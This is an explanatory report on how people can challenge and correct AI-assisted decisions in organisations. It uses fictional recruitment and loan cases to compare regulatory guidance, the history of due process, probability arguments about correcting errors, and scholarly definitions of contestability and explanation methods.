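# Contestability and Transparency of AI Outputs in Organisations

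## From an AI output to an organisation's decision

Contestability means that a person can challenge an AI system's output, or a decision an organisation made with the system's help, and get it changed if it was wrong. Transparency means disclosing information about a system, an output or a decision to someone who can use it. Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can question it and impose consequences. Governments and companies tend to promise all three together, reasoning that people can correct a system's mistakes if they can see what it did and make somebody answer for it.

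In this report, an output is anything an AI system produces for an organisation to use, such as a score, ranking, classification, recommendation or piece of text. Recruitment is a convenient example because it has few stages and many readers have been through them. The use of AI in recruitment is also growing. In a survey by the UK's Institute of Student Employers, 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

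### One rejected application

Joan, a fictional candidate, applies to a retailer for a job as a warehouse planner. The process she goes through follows two March 2026 publications by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator: *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* and *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*.

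Joan uploads her CV and answers a chatbot's questions. The retailer bought the recruitment software from another company, and a hiring manager chose in advance which skills and traits it should look for. The software compares Joan's CV and answers with those settings and computes an overall "fit" score of 54 out of 100. On the recruiter's screen, every score below 60 appears in red. The recruiter has 400 applications. She reads the green ones carefully and some of the amber ones, then skims the red list and rejects everyone on it. Joan gets a standard letter in the recruiter's name that mentions neither the software nor the score.

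Suppose the score was wrong because the software failed to read the second page of Joan's CV, where she lists the planning certificate the job requires. With that page, her score would have been 71.

The company that built and sold the software is the provider, and the retailer that uses it is the deployer. Joan is the decision subject, the person about whom the deployer decides. A reviewer is anyone who examines an output or a decision with the authority to change it. The recruiter could have been a reviewer if she had opened Joan's file before the letter went out. If Joan complains, the retailer may ask a colleague to look again, and that colleague would also be a reviewer. The knowledge and authority needed to correct the mistake are divided among these parties. Joan knows what is on page two, the retailer can reopen the application, and probably only the provider can find out why the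 software skipped a page. Applicants sometimes take a provider to court. *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) reports that American applicants have sued Workday, a large supplier of human-resources software, alleging that its AI tools discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants.

### When an output becomes a decision

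Joan's score of 54 is an output, and her rejection is a decision. Sometimes an output becomes a decision without anyone's involvement. In other cases, as *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) points out, the output only assists a person who decides. An error in the output does not always make the decision wrong, and a wrong decision does not always come from an error in the output. If Joan's true score were 58, the output would still be wrong, but the retailer would have rejected her anyway. If the software had correctly scored her at 71 but the recruiter had rejected her by clicking on the wrong row, only the decision would be wrong.

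Whether a decision is fully automated or AI-assisted depends on what people do with the output. Under UK law, a decision is solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. The test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, or simply applies the system's result. In an ICO example very close to Joan's case, a manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on "green" candidates and only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicks to make them. A "green" candidate in the same round, whose answers the manager weighs up, gets an AI-assisted decision. The hiring manager's earlier choice of settings makes no difference to Joan's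 case, because it came long before any decision about her.

The line can fall where an applicant would not expect it. Suppose the retailer's form asks whether the candidate has the right to work in the UK, and the software rejects everyone who answers no. In the ICO's view, this is not automated decision-making in the legal sense, because the tool only applies an outcome that a person set in advance for a yes-or-no answer. To the applicant, this looks the same as an instant rejection for a low fit score. The classification matters because UK data protection law provides particular safeguards for solely automated decisions, including a right to contest them.

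Employers seem to misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, according to the *Introduction* to its recruitment findings. Most thought it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were. These figures can't be generalised to all employers, because the ICO picked firms that already looked likely to use automated tools. The employers also took part voluntarily and were not audited, according to the summary in the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*. The findings are still a good reason to distrust the label "decision support" when it comes from the organisation making the decisions. The ICO had noted in an earlier report that many providers neither designed nor marketed their tools for making decisions, but that employers used them to do so anyway.

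### Where the idea came from

The wish to contest decisions made from files and by machines is older than machine learning. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled for John Kelly, whose welfare payments New York City had stopped without a full hearing, because due process requires an opportunity to be heard. Two years later, a US government advisory committee examined the dangers of large computer databases, and its report endorsed a right to correct inaccurate entries, according to a Columbia University lecture on contestability and law. Congress had already passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to protect consumers from inaccurate or opaque credit data. The act also covers reports on people for employment purposes, as Jacobs explains in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological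 Due Process* that automation was undermining the right to a hearing, because people received no meaningful notice and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold, a company whose software vets candidates for large employers, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, alleging that it did not let them see and correct the information it held on them (Fortune, 2026). Eightfold disputes the allegations, and by late April the case was before a federal court in California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

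Europe first regulated automated decisions through data protection law. France legislated on them in 1978, and Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive restricted them across the bloc. Its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, strengthened the safeguards. Article 22(3) gives people subject to certain solely automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Contestability then spread from data protection law to statements of AI principles. Australia's draft AI ethics framework of 2019 called for an efficient process by which people could challenge the use or output of an algorithm that affects them. Lyons and colleagues believe it was the first such framework to treat contestability as a principle in its own right, though the organisations that commented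 on it disagreed about what the word meant. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) included a right to contest in its recommendations on AI. "Contestability and redress" is the fifth of the UK's AI principles, and *Principle 5 Contestability and Redress*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, paraphrases it to include telling people that an AI system informed a decision about them.

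### Five steps and their arithmetic

Behind these rules and principles is an argument about how a wrong output gets corrected. In Joan's case it runs as follows.

1. Joan learns that the retailer used an AI output about her.
2. She obtains material that could show the output to be wrong.
3. She files a challenge.
4. A reviewer with the authority to change the decision detects the error.
5. The retailer carries out the correction, and someone repairs the fault if it keeps recurring.

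Lyons and colleagues found much the same sequence in the Australian submissions: a person must know of the decision and how to contest it, needs an explanation to judge whether contesting it is worthwhile, needs a route to a review, and finally receives a new decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a "contestation pipeline" that can break at five points. The person may not know why the decision went against her. She may have an explanation but no evidence to check it against, or evidence but no forum to take it to. The forum may have no standards for deciding who is right, and a successful challenge may lead to no remedy.

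Stewart's stages mostly concern what institutions offer, while steps three and four above depend on what people do: whether Joan bothers to complain when she could, and whether the reviewer notices the missing page. Among 168 legal cases that Stewart collected and coded alone, lack of access to evidence was the main obstacle in 126, while opacity, the failure at the start of the chain, accounted for only 7%. Stewart acknowledges that this reflects which failures are observable in litigation and need not reflect how common each one is. People who never hear of an output rarely sue over it, so court records are a poor guide to how many drop out at step one.

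Since each step presupposes the ones before it, the share of wrong outputs that get corrected in this way is a product. Let p₁ be the probability that a person with a wrong output learns that the organisation used one. Let p₂ be the probability that she obtains useful material, given that she has learned of the output; p₃ the probability that she files a challenge, given both; and so on to p₅, the probability that the organisation carries out the correction once a reviewer has found the error. Then

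share of wrong outputs corrected = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

This is the chain rule of probability. Each factor takes the earlier steps as given, so the steps need not be independent. The product leaves out corrections that happen in other ways, as when a recruiter spots the missing page unprompted, or when Joan complains without evidence and succeeds by luck.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the multiplication. They start with 1,000 applicants whom the retailer rejected because of a wrong score.

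| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Applicants remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the output | 0.8 | 800 |
| Obtains material | 0.5 | 400 |
| Files a challenge | 0.2 | 80 |
| Reviewer detects the error | 0.6 | 48 |
| Retailer corrects the decision | 0.9 | 43 |

The product is 0.0432, or 4.3%. About 957 of the 1,000 wrong rejections stand, although four of the five probabilities are at least one half. The retailer's own complaints file would show a much higher correction rate of more than half, because the retailer corrected the outcome for 43 of the 80 applicants with a wrong score who complained.

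A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor. With one applicant in five filing a challenge, perfect performance at the other four steps would still correct only 20% of the errors. Raising the last step alone from 0.9 to 1 would increase the share of errors corrected from 4.3% to 4.8%. Giving useful material to everyone who knows of the output would double that share to 8.6%, if the other factors stayed the same.

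Changing the rate at one step may also change the rates at later steps. Suppose the retailer starts telling every applicant about the software, so that p₁ rises from 0.8 to 1, but none of the 200 newly informed applicants takes the matter any further. Then p₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the total remains 4.3%. Later rates can also rise, if better material persuades more people to complain and makes the error easier for a reviewer to see. The overall effect of an improvement therefore cannot be calculated by assuming that the later rates stay the same; someone has to measure them.

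### Control over the case and control over the system

Suppose Joan succeeds and the retailer invites her to an interview. The retailer has exercised case-level control, the power to correct one decision, but the software still skips the second page of CVs laid out like hers. Changing that, or switching the software off, takes system-level control, which different people may hold. A reviewer in the personnel department can reinstate Joan, but fixing the software probably requires the provider, or at least whoever manages the contract. Either kind of control can be exercised without the other. A retailer could grant every well-founded complaint for years without fixing the software, or fix it and never reopen the applications already rejected.

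The 0.9 in the table covers only the correction of the individual decision. Repairing the fault does not change that share, but it reduces the number of later wrong outputs.

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on AI in US government decisions, points out that contesting a specific decision can uncover systemic errors. A simple calculation gives this some support. If each wrongly rejected applicant has a 4.3% chance of getting through all five steps, and the same fault affects 100 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.957¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Under these assumptions, a complaints process that fails nearly everyone who needs it could still alert the retailer to almost every widespread fault, provided somebody investigates why Joan's second page went missing instead of just restoring her application.

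That calculation assumes that the 100 cases succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when they share one employer, one letter template and one complaints desk. If the retailer never mentions the software, all 100 applicants fail at the first step. Some faults are also hard to detect from a single case. Several of the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed noted that an individual can hardly contest the data used to train a system, or recognise discrimination from her own result alone. Joan can tell that her certificate went unread, but not that the software gives applicants over 50 lower scores. The same submissions called for independent oversight, monitoring and auditing alongside individual challenges, partly so that the work of finding errors would not fall entirely on the people harmed by them.

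## What it means for an output to be contestable

Joan's retailer could say that its decisions are already contestable, because the rejection letter has an email address at the bottom. People who have tried to define contestability disagree about what it requires, so whether an email address is enough depends on the definition.

### The Australian submissions

Australia's draft ethics framework of 2019 drew more than 130 submissions from multinationals such as Microsoft and Adobe, small firms, public bodies, academics, community groups and individuals. Lyons and colleagues read the 116 submitted with consent to publish and analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or related terms. Most of these came from academia and the private sector, so the study is a better guide to the range of views than to how common each one is.

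The submitters agreed that contestability should protect individuals, but some treated it as a principle in its own right, a democratic entitlement to question power, while others saw it as a tool for achieving fairness, accountability or autonomy. Lyons and colleagues point out that the difference has practical consequences, because an organisation that values contestability only as a means to transparency could send out explanations and treat the right to challenge as optional.

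Submitters also disagreed about its scope. Microsoft thought the draft focused too narrowly on the algorithm and proposed covering the whole AI system. Other submitters wanted people to be able to challenge the design, the training data and the decision rules. Several thought that lawyers or other groups should be able to act for an affected person. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner wanted to extend the right to people whom an algorithm might affect in future.

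Most submitters assumed that people could challenge AI decisions in the same way as human ones, by complaining to the organisation and then going to an ombudsman, regulator or court. The AI Now Institute was among the few that wanted the AI system itself to include a way to challenge its decisions. One submitter claimed a right to have a person make the final decision, while National Australia Bank warned that human reviewers can introduce bias and reach results that nobody can reproduce.

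### What each definition would require of the retailer

Marco Almada's account of contestability in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) starts from the right to human intervention in data protection law. At a minimum, he argues, users and third parties must be able to "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision" (quoted in *Designing for Contestation*, 2021). He wants developers to build this in from the start, which he calls contestability by design. He also wants a representative sample of the people affected to take part in the design, so that risks are found before anyone needs to complain.

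On this view, the retailer's email address is adequate only if somebody who can change the decision reads the messages. The retailer should also have asked for a challenge route when it bought the software, and somebody should have consulted applicants about how the software reads CVs. Applicants with two-page CVs might have caught Joan's problem at that stage.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) extends the requirement to the whole life of a system, which should be open and responsive to human intervention from the first business case to daily operation. Its framework, based on a literature review, has five system features and six development practices. At the retailer, the features might look like this.

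| Feature | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | An independent program also scores each CV, and a person checks any large disagreement |
| Interactive control over automated decisions | The recruiter can correct a score, or Joan can supply missing information |
| Explanations of system behaviour | Joan learns that the software scored her, why, and how to object; the retailer logs the inputs and the state of the model |
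| Human review and intervention requests | Joan can put her case to a person with the authority to change the decision |
| Tools for scrutiny by subjects or third parties | Outsiders can see documentation and performance figures for the whole system |

The six practices begin before the software exists. The organisation assesses likely harms (ex-ante safeguards) and lets the people affected argue about what the system should measure. The framework calls the second practice "agonistic", meaning it treats continuing disagreement as normal and useful. The organisation then assures quality during development and after deployment, teaches users what the system can and cannot do (risk mitigation), and accepts third-party oversight. The provider would be responsible for much of this, because the retailer bought finished software.

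The framework remains largely untested. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that most of the works behind the framework are theoretical, and *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have evaluated little of this design knowledge with practitioners.

*Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that the GDPR's right to contest goes beyond a right to human intervention or a general objection to the outcome. As Alfrink and colleagues summarise Sarra's position, a person who contests a decision makes an argued defence. She therefore needs to know how the organisation reached the decision and why it thinks the decision is right, and somebody has to answer her arguments. The retailer would owe Joan a reply to what she wrote. If an employee rescored her application and sent her a new decision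 without answering her arguments, she would have received human intervention but not the exchange Sarra has in mind.

*Contestable Camera Cars* summarises work by Henin and Le Métayer that focuses on what such a reply must contain. They distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached its result, from a justification, which defends the result by appeal to a norm outside the system. "You scored 54 because the software found no planning certificate" is an explanation. A justification would give reasons why a warehouse planner needs the certificate and why 60 is a reasonable threshold. Henin and Le Métayer hold that someone contesting a decision needs both, because she is trying to show that the decision is inappropriate.

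Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, tried to make contestability measurable. They define it as a property that enables affected people to challenge, scrutinise and influence a system's present outcomes or its future decision-making. Their formula for a system A is, in simplified notation,

Contest(A) = α·X + β·S + γ·min SR

X is the condition that every explanation gives all affected parties something they are able to act on. S is the condition that, for each party, at least one challenge succeeds, by correcting the decision or changing the system. SR is the rate at which a party's challenges succeed, and the formula uses the lowest rate among the parties. α, β and γ are weights.

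Using the lowest rate is a good idea, because the retailer could not raise its result by listening only to its own managers. But a success rate does not measure whether the challenges were justified. A retailer that granted every complaint would score higher than one that made few mistakes and rejected unfounded complaints.

Moreira and colleagues offer the Contestability Assessment Score, a weighted sum of eight properties that an assessor rates with a questionnaire. One of their examples is a hospital system that helps radiologists read chest X-rays. The last column of the table below adds an invented retailer that has perfect documentation but no way for anyone to challenge a score.

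| Property | Weight | Hospital system (Moreira and colleagues) | Invented retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.30 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 0.072 | 0.12 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
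| Total | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.59 |

At the hospital, clinicians can dispute a reading, but patients have no formal appeal and nobody tells them they may object. The invented retailer scores higher than the hospital even though no one can object to anything, because in a weighted sum good explanations make up for a missing complaints channel. Users of the score may choose other weights, but explainability has to keep the largest. In the five-step product, by contrast, the share of errors corrected is zero if nobody can file a challenge, however good the explanations are.

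The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) give the narrowest definition in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They treat a decision as contestable if the person affected receives information that could support a demand for its revocation, their shorthand for several remedies, including a review or a rerun. The information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but it need not prove that the decision must be overturned. The retailer could satisfy this definition by telling Joan that the software had read one page of a two-page file. The definition does not cover the legal and institutional conditions that determine whether anyone then listens to her.

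### Related notions

An explanation can leave Joan with no way to act. If the letter said that the software had found no planning certificate, she would understand the rejection but still have nobody to contact about it. Information can also be useful to her without explaining the decision. "Pages read: 1 of 2" does not explain how the software weighs qualifications, but it gives her a good reason to demand a review.

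Recourse is advice on how to get a better result next time. Huang and Grote call it forward-looking and cooperative because the person accepts the decision as correct, whereas someone who contests a decision suspects an error in it. The same sentence can serve both purposes. "You would have reached the interview with a planning certificate" is recourse for an applicant who lacks one but could take the course. For Joan, who has the certificate, it is evidence of a mistake. Usually, though, recourse and contestation need different information. Recourse has to concern something the applicant can change, such as how many internships she has done, while a complaint of discrimination tends to concern something she can't, such as her race or age.

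An organisation can give staff complete freedom to override an output, meaning to depart from it, without giving the people affected any say. Amsterdam's parking enforcement allows both overrides and appeals. *Contestable Camera Cars* describes how camera cars scan number plates and check them against a parking register. If nobody pays for a parked vehicle within five minutes of the scan, an inspector looks at four photographs before the city issues a fine. An inspector who sees a van unloading can override the output by stopping the fine, and the driver may never hear about it. A driver who is fined has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photographs.

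An appeal is only one way to contest an output, and it comes after the decision. Joan could have contested the output earlier if the application form had shown her what the software extracted from her CV ("Qualifications: none found") and let her correct it.

With an opt-out, Joan could have asked for a person instead of the software to read her application. That would have prevented this error, but she would have had to choose before knowing that the software would misread her CV. Opting out after the rejection would not reopen her application.

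Redress means correcting a wrong, for example through a new decision or compensation. If the retailer discovered the fault itself and paid £200 to every applicant it had wrongly rejected, they would all get redress without challenging anything. Joan, however, might win her challenge after someone else had started the job. She would have a corrected score but no redress unless the retailer offered her something else. Many Australian submissions asked for both redress and a right to contest.

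### Applicants and staff as challengers

Joan's recruiter may also want to dispute the score of 54, and some of the earliest research on contestability was about people in her position. Lyons and colleagues report that Hirsch and colleagues (2017) developed a system that evaluates how psychotherapists conduct therapy. The therapist is both an expert user of the system and the person it assesses. Hirsch and colleagues worried that someone could use the results as a blunt assessment tool, so they wanted therapists to be able to correct errors and record disagreement. They recommended testing the system to improve its accuracy, explaining results with confidence scores and a way to trace each one, training users, and continuing to monitor for systemic faults.

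In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan write about the professions more generally. They start from the fear that tools will control the people meant to use them, and from reports of blind deference to AI systems. In related work that Lyons and colleagues summarise, Mulligan and Kluttz argue that expert users should be able to criticise and correct a system's reasoning, partly because doing so helps them feel they share responsibility for the result.

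The two kinds of challenger know different things. Joan knows that she has the certificate but sees only her own score, while the recruiter sees 400 scores and could notice that CVs with a certain layout all do badly. The recruiter can also act before the letter goes out. But she may hesitate to criticise software that her manager chose, and she loses nothing if Joan's rejection stands. She could save Joan's application by overriding the score, but to challenge the output she would also have to tell the retailer or the provider that it was wrong. Whether staff notice errors in practice is a separate, empirical question.

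An organisation can let the people who use an output contest it without giving the same right to the people it affects. The hospital that Moreira and colleagues describe lets clinicians escalate a disputed reading but gives patients no way to do so. An employer does the reverse if it accepts complaints from applicants but instructs recruiters to follow the score.

### Hard cases

Suppose Joan appeals and the retailer reruns her file through the same software. The software skips the second page again, and the score is still 54. If she sends the CV in a different layout, the score may be 71. A rerun can therefore correct a bad input, but it can't reveal a fault present in both runs. Huang and Grote could still call the decision contestable, since Joan may have all the information she needs to demand a review. But the procedure doesn't meet Almada's minimum requirement of human intervention.

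This appeal is weak mainly because it depends on the same software, and less because no person is involved. Lyons and colleagues note that Almada himself suggested a trusted third party's algorithm might carry out reviews. A different program might well have read page two. Sarra would reject any fully automated reply because he thinks a person and a machine cannot meaningfully exchange arguments. That view was easier to defend in 2020 than it is now that language models can write a fluent answer to almost any objection. Still, a well-argued letter would not help Joan if it defended a score that nobody had checked independently.

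A human reviewer can be just as useless. If a complaints officer reads Joan's file, finds the certificate and agrees with her, but has no power to reopen an application, Joan has won a real exchange of arguments and is still rejected, so Sarra's dialogue is not sufficient by itself. Alfrink and colleagues require reviewers to have the authority and capability to change earlier decisions. They also cite Almada's warning about reviewers who see only what the AI system shows them. An officer who could overturn the rejection but saw only the number 54 would have no reason to do so. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority, recommends assessing a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls for a "credible second look" with an impartial reviewer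 and effective remedies, and warns that people learn from appeals without these that the process is a performance.

The retailer might instead have an excellent review procedure that it mentions only in the fourteenth paragraph of its privacy policy. Joan's rejection would then be formally contestable, but not by Abiri's standard, which requires that people know they can contest a decision and how to do it. A survey of 519 social media users by Myers West gives this standard some support. *Designing for Contestation* reports that 245 of them chose not to appeal against a platform's decision, and that some of these said they did not know how, while others expected no response. It seems best to treat contestability as a matter of degree, so that a right most applicants don't know about makes a decision only slightly contestable.

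The definitions differ most when the output is correct but the rule behind it is unjust. Suppose the hiring manager's settings deduct 20 points for any career break of more than a year. Maria, another applicant, spent two years caring for her father. The software reads her CV correctly and gives her 50 instead of 70.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) bases challenges on the decision maker's own ethical principles and the risk of error it has accepted. It argues for this on practical grounds, since most disputes never reach a court and an organisation that remains committed to its principles should give way when someone shows that it has broken them. Maria could therefore hold the retailer to a public promise to welcome carers back to work, but she has little to appeal to if it has made no such promise and sincerely believes in the deduction. Under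 Henin and Le Métayer's approach, she has more to appeal to because she can cite norms from outside the retailer, such as equality law. Huang and Grote would let her object if the score depended on a feature that the law or another accepted framework rules out. They would treat her wider objections as a question about whether using the model is justified at all, which in their view calls for different information and safeguards. On the life-cycle view, carers should have been able to argue about the deduction before the retailer adopted it.

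Winning an individual case may also leave a bad rule in place. For four years, an Australian government system known as robo-debt compared welfare payments with tax returns and automatically sent people debt notices. The government pressed people to prove that they owed nothing, although it bore the burden of proof. A tribunal overturned some of the debts, but the government kept using the system. According to Lyons and colleagues, the government conceded that the system was unlawful, and agreed to refund payments, only after a class action.

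### A working definition

From here on, contestability means that a decision subject, or a member of staff who has to use an output, can challenge the output or the decision based on it and get it changed if it is wrong. This must be possible in practice, so the retailer's decisions become more contestable as more applicants with wrong scores can complete the five steps. An output or decision is wrong if it fails a standard independent of the output, such as the facts, the organisation's stated criteria or the law. Maria's score is contestable if equality law forbids the deduction and somebody with the power to change her result will hear the argument.

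The definition requires a check that could produce a different answer and someone who will act on it. The reviewer does not have to be human, though the law may require one who is. The definition also leaves out Sarra's exchange of arguments, because the retailer could restore Joan's missing page without discussing it with her. People who value being heard for its own sake will think it requires too little.

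The definition also excludes participation in design. If the retailer had consulted applicants before buying the software, it might have prevented errors like Joan's, but the remaining errors would have been no easier to challenge. Compensation is also outside the definition, as is whether an employer should score applicants with software at all. If the retailer's deduction for career breaks is legal and consistent with its own commitments, Maria can campaign against it, but her score is not wrong in the sense used here.

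## What would show that an output is wrong

Joan's case is easy to prove because anyone who opens her CV can see the certificate. Many outputs are predictions, which are harder to check. Colin, another fictional applicant, asks a bank for a £10,000 loan. The bank's model estimates a 0.76 probability that he will repay, but the bank approves only applicants above 0.80, so it rejects him. Nobody can then find out whether he would have repaid the loan.

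*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, sets out which evidence should make an organisation in the bank's position reverse its decision.

### What "correct" means for a prediction

Let y be 1 if Colin would repay and 0 if he would not. A decision of 1 means approval and 0 means rejection. The normatively correct decision is

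d* = y

"Normatively" refers to the bank's own principle of lending to people who will repay, whether or not that is a good principle.

The bank cannot observe y, so it relies on features x, such as income and existing debts. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with those features repays. The bank also chooses a threshold τ, which sets how much risk of a wrong decision it accepts. The epistemically correct decision, meaning the right one given those features, is

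d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

The bank does not know p(x) either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of Colin's features, x̃, which may contain mistakes. Its actual decision is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

Since 0.76 is below 0.80, Colin gets a 0.

His rejection is normatively contestable if it differs from d*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). If his true probability of repaying is 0.83, the rejection is epistemically wrong, even if he would have lost his job a year later and defaulted. Conversely, rejecting an applicant whose records all point to default would be epistemically correct but normatively wrong if she would have won the lottery and repaid.

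The two weaker levels of contestability concern possible applicants whose features are very close to Colin's.

| Level, strongest first | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank rejected someone who would repay | Overruling evidence that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank rejected someone whose true features put him above the threshold | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
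| Somewhere contestability | The model would decide wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that only the top two levels justify a reversal. Most models make some mistakes, so a mistake about a similar applicant is weak evidence of a mistake about Colin.

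### Explanations that clash with intuition

The bottom two rows challenge a popular idea about explanations, which Selbst and Barocas (2018) describe in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. An explanation reveals a pattern the model relies on, someone compares the pattern with what she knows about the world, and if the two conflict, she has grounds to object. In their best example, a model for predicting complications from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can tell this is wrong. Asthma patients had done better in the data because they went to hospital earlier and received more intensive treatment.

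Freiesleben and colleagues apply the idea to lending with three common methods. Each method measures how changing the model's inputs affects its output, without looking inside the model.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an applicant's features that would have reversed the decision. In a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom their model rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. This conflicts with the intuition that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision.

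LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, collects the model's estimate for each, and fits a weighted sum to those estimates. The sign of each weight shows whether increasing that feature raises or lowers the estimate for similar applicants. For the same German applicant, the requested amount had a positive weight, as if asking for more money made repayment more likely.

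Anchors searches for a short rule that nearly always determines the decision in similar cases. For another rejected applicant, the rule combined a certain current-account status with a loan of more than 31.5 months. Someone who believes that large savings justify a long loan would object, because the rule does not include savings.

The first two examples come from a decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues allowed to overfit. It classified 68% of test applicants correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for 70%. No sensible bank would use this tree, but it makes the clashes easy to see.

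Selbst and Barocas are wary of relying on intuition. It catches patterns that are obviously wrong, but machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns nobody expected. If the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer, a doctor could not easily have said whether this was a fluke or a discovery. People also readily invent stories to fit a pattern. In a well-known demonstration of LIME, a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and that the opposite story would have been just as convincing. They want organisations to document how they develop models so that others can judge their choices.

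The objection from Freiesleben and colleagues applies even when the intuition is sound. Suppose the two German applications really should get the same decision. One of the decisions must then be wrong, but it could be the approval at 1,382. (The intuition itself can fail. A bank may reasonably reject a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old who is legally able to take out a loan.)

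A LIME weight with the wrong sign is even weaker evidence that an output is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues construct a model whose estimates fall from 1.0 to 0.6 while the true probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7. LIME correctly shows that the model's trend is backwards. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model still makes the right decision in approving everyone in that range, because the true probability is never below 0.5.

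An Anchor that conflicts with a sound rule can show that the model gets some similar cases wrong, though perhaps not the applicant's own. If the rule covers Colin's own case, his rejection is wrong, but he can prove that from the rule without the Anchor.

Counterfactuals are stronger evidence that an output is wrong when they involve a feature the organisation should not have used at all. Huang and Grote give the example "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". The applicant does not need to show that the model predicts badly, because the law forbids using that feature. But the applicant may not receive that counterfactual, since many are true of the same decision and the employer can send the one that suits it best. The applicant may also need to test combinations of features. For example, a model could reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only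 her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her as a white man. Testing every combination takes three tests for two forbidden features and 31 for five.

### Evidence about Colin himself

Colin's bank writes to him, "We would have approved your application if you earned £3,000 more." This is recourse, and in effect the bank is advising him to find better-paid work.

The bank, however, took Colin's income from an old payslip and recorded it as £31,000. He earns £36,000, which is £2,000 more than he needed. With the correct income, the model gives him 0.83. Colin can't spot the mistake from the letter, because it gives the £3,000 difference but not the income the bank used. "If you earned £34,000" would have alerted him. Huang and Grote make a similar point about a mortgage applicant with a wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual reveals such an error only if it concerns the incorrect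 entry, so it would be simpler for the bank to show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a rejection is epistemically wrong if the applicant can prove his true features, the corrected features reverse the decision, and the model decides correctly when it has the right data. The last condition is strong, but the bank can hardly dispute it after relying on the same model to reject Colin. A corrected record is the most convincing evidence in the framework because it concerns only Colin and the bank can check its effect by running the model again.

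Now suppose that the bank had his income right and the score really is 0.76. Colin has a temporary job, but he has signed a contract for a permanent one that starts next month. The bank's form has no field for future employment, so nobody entered the contract and the model could not use it. In the framework, the contract is overruling evidence if

P(repays | features) ≤ 0.80, but P(repays | features and contract) > 0.80

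The bank could then be right about people with Colin's recorded features and still be wrong to reject him. Huang and Grote describe a similar case in medicine. A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. This would make sense for most vegans, whose diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

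Freiesleben and colleagues defend using such evidence on the principle that beliefs should take account of all available evidence. They also offer a theorem that, on average, an ideal model with additional features makes no more normatively wrong decisions than one without them. But their proof works only for a threshold of 0.5, and the result can fail at Colin's bank.

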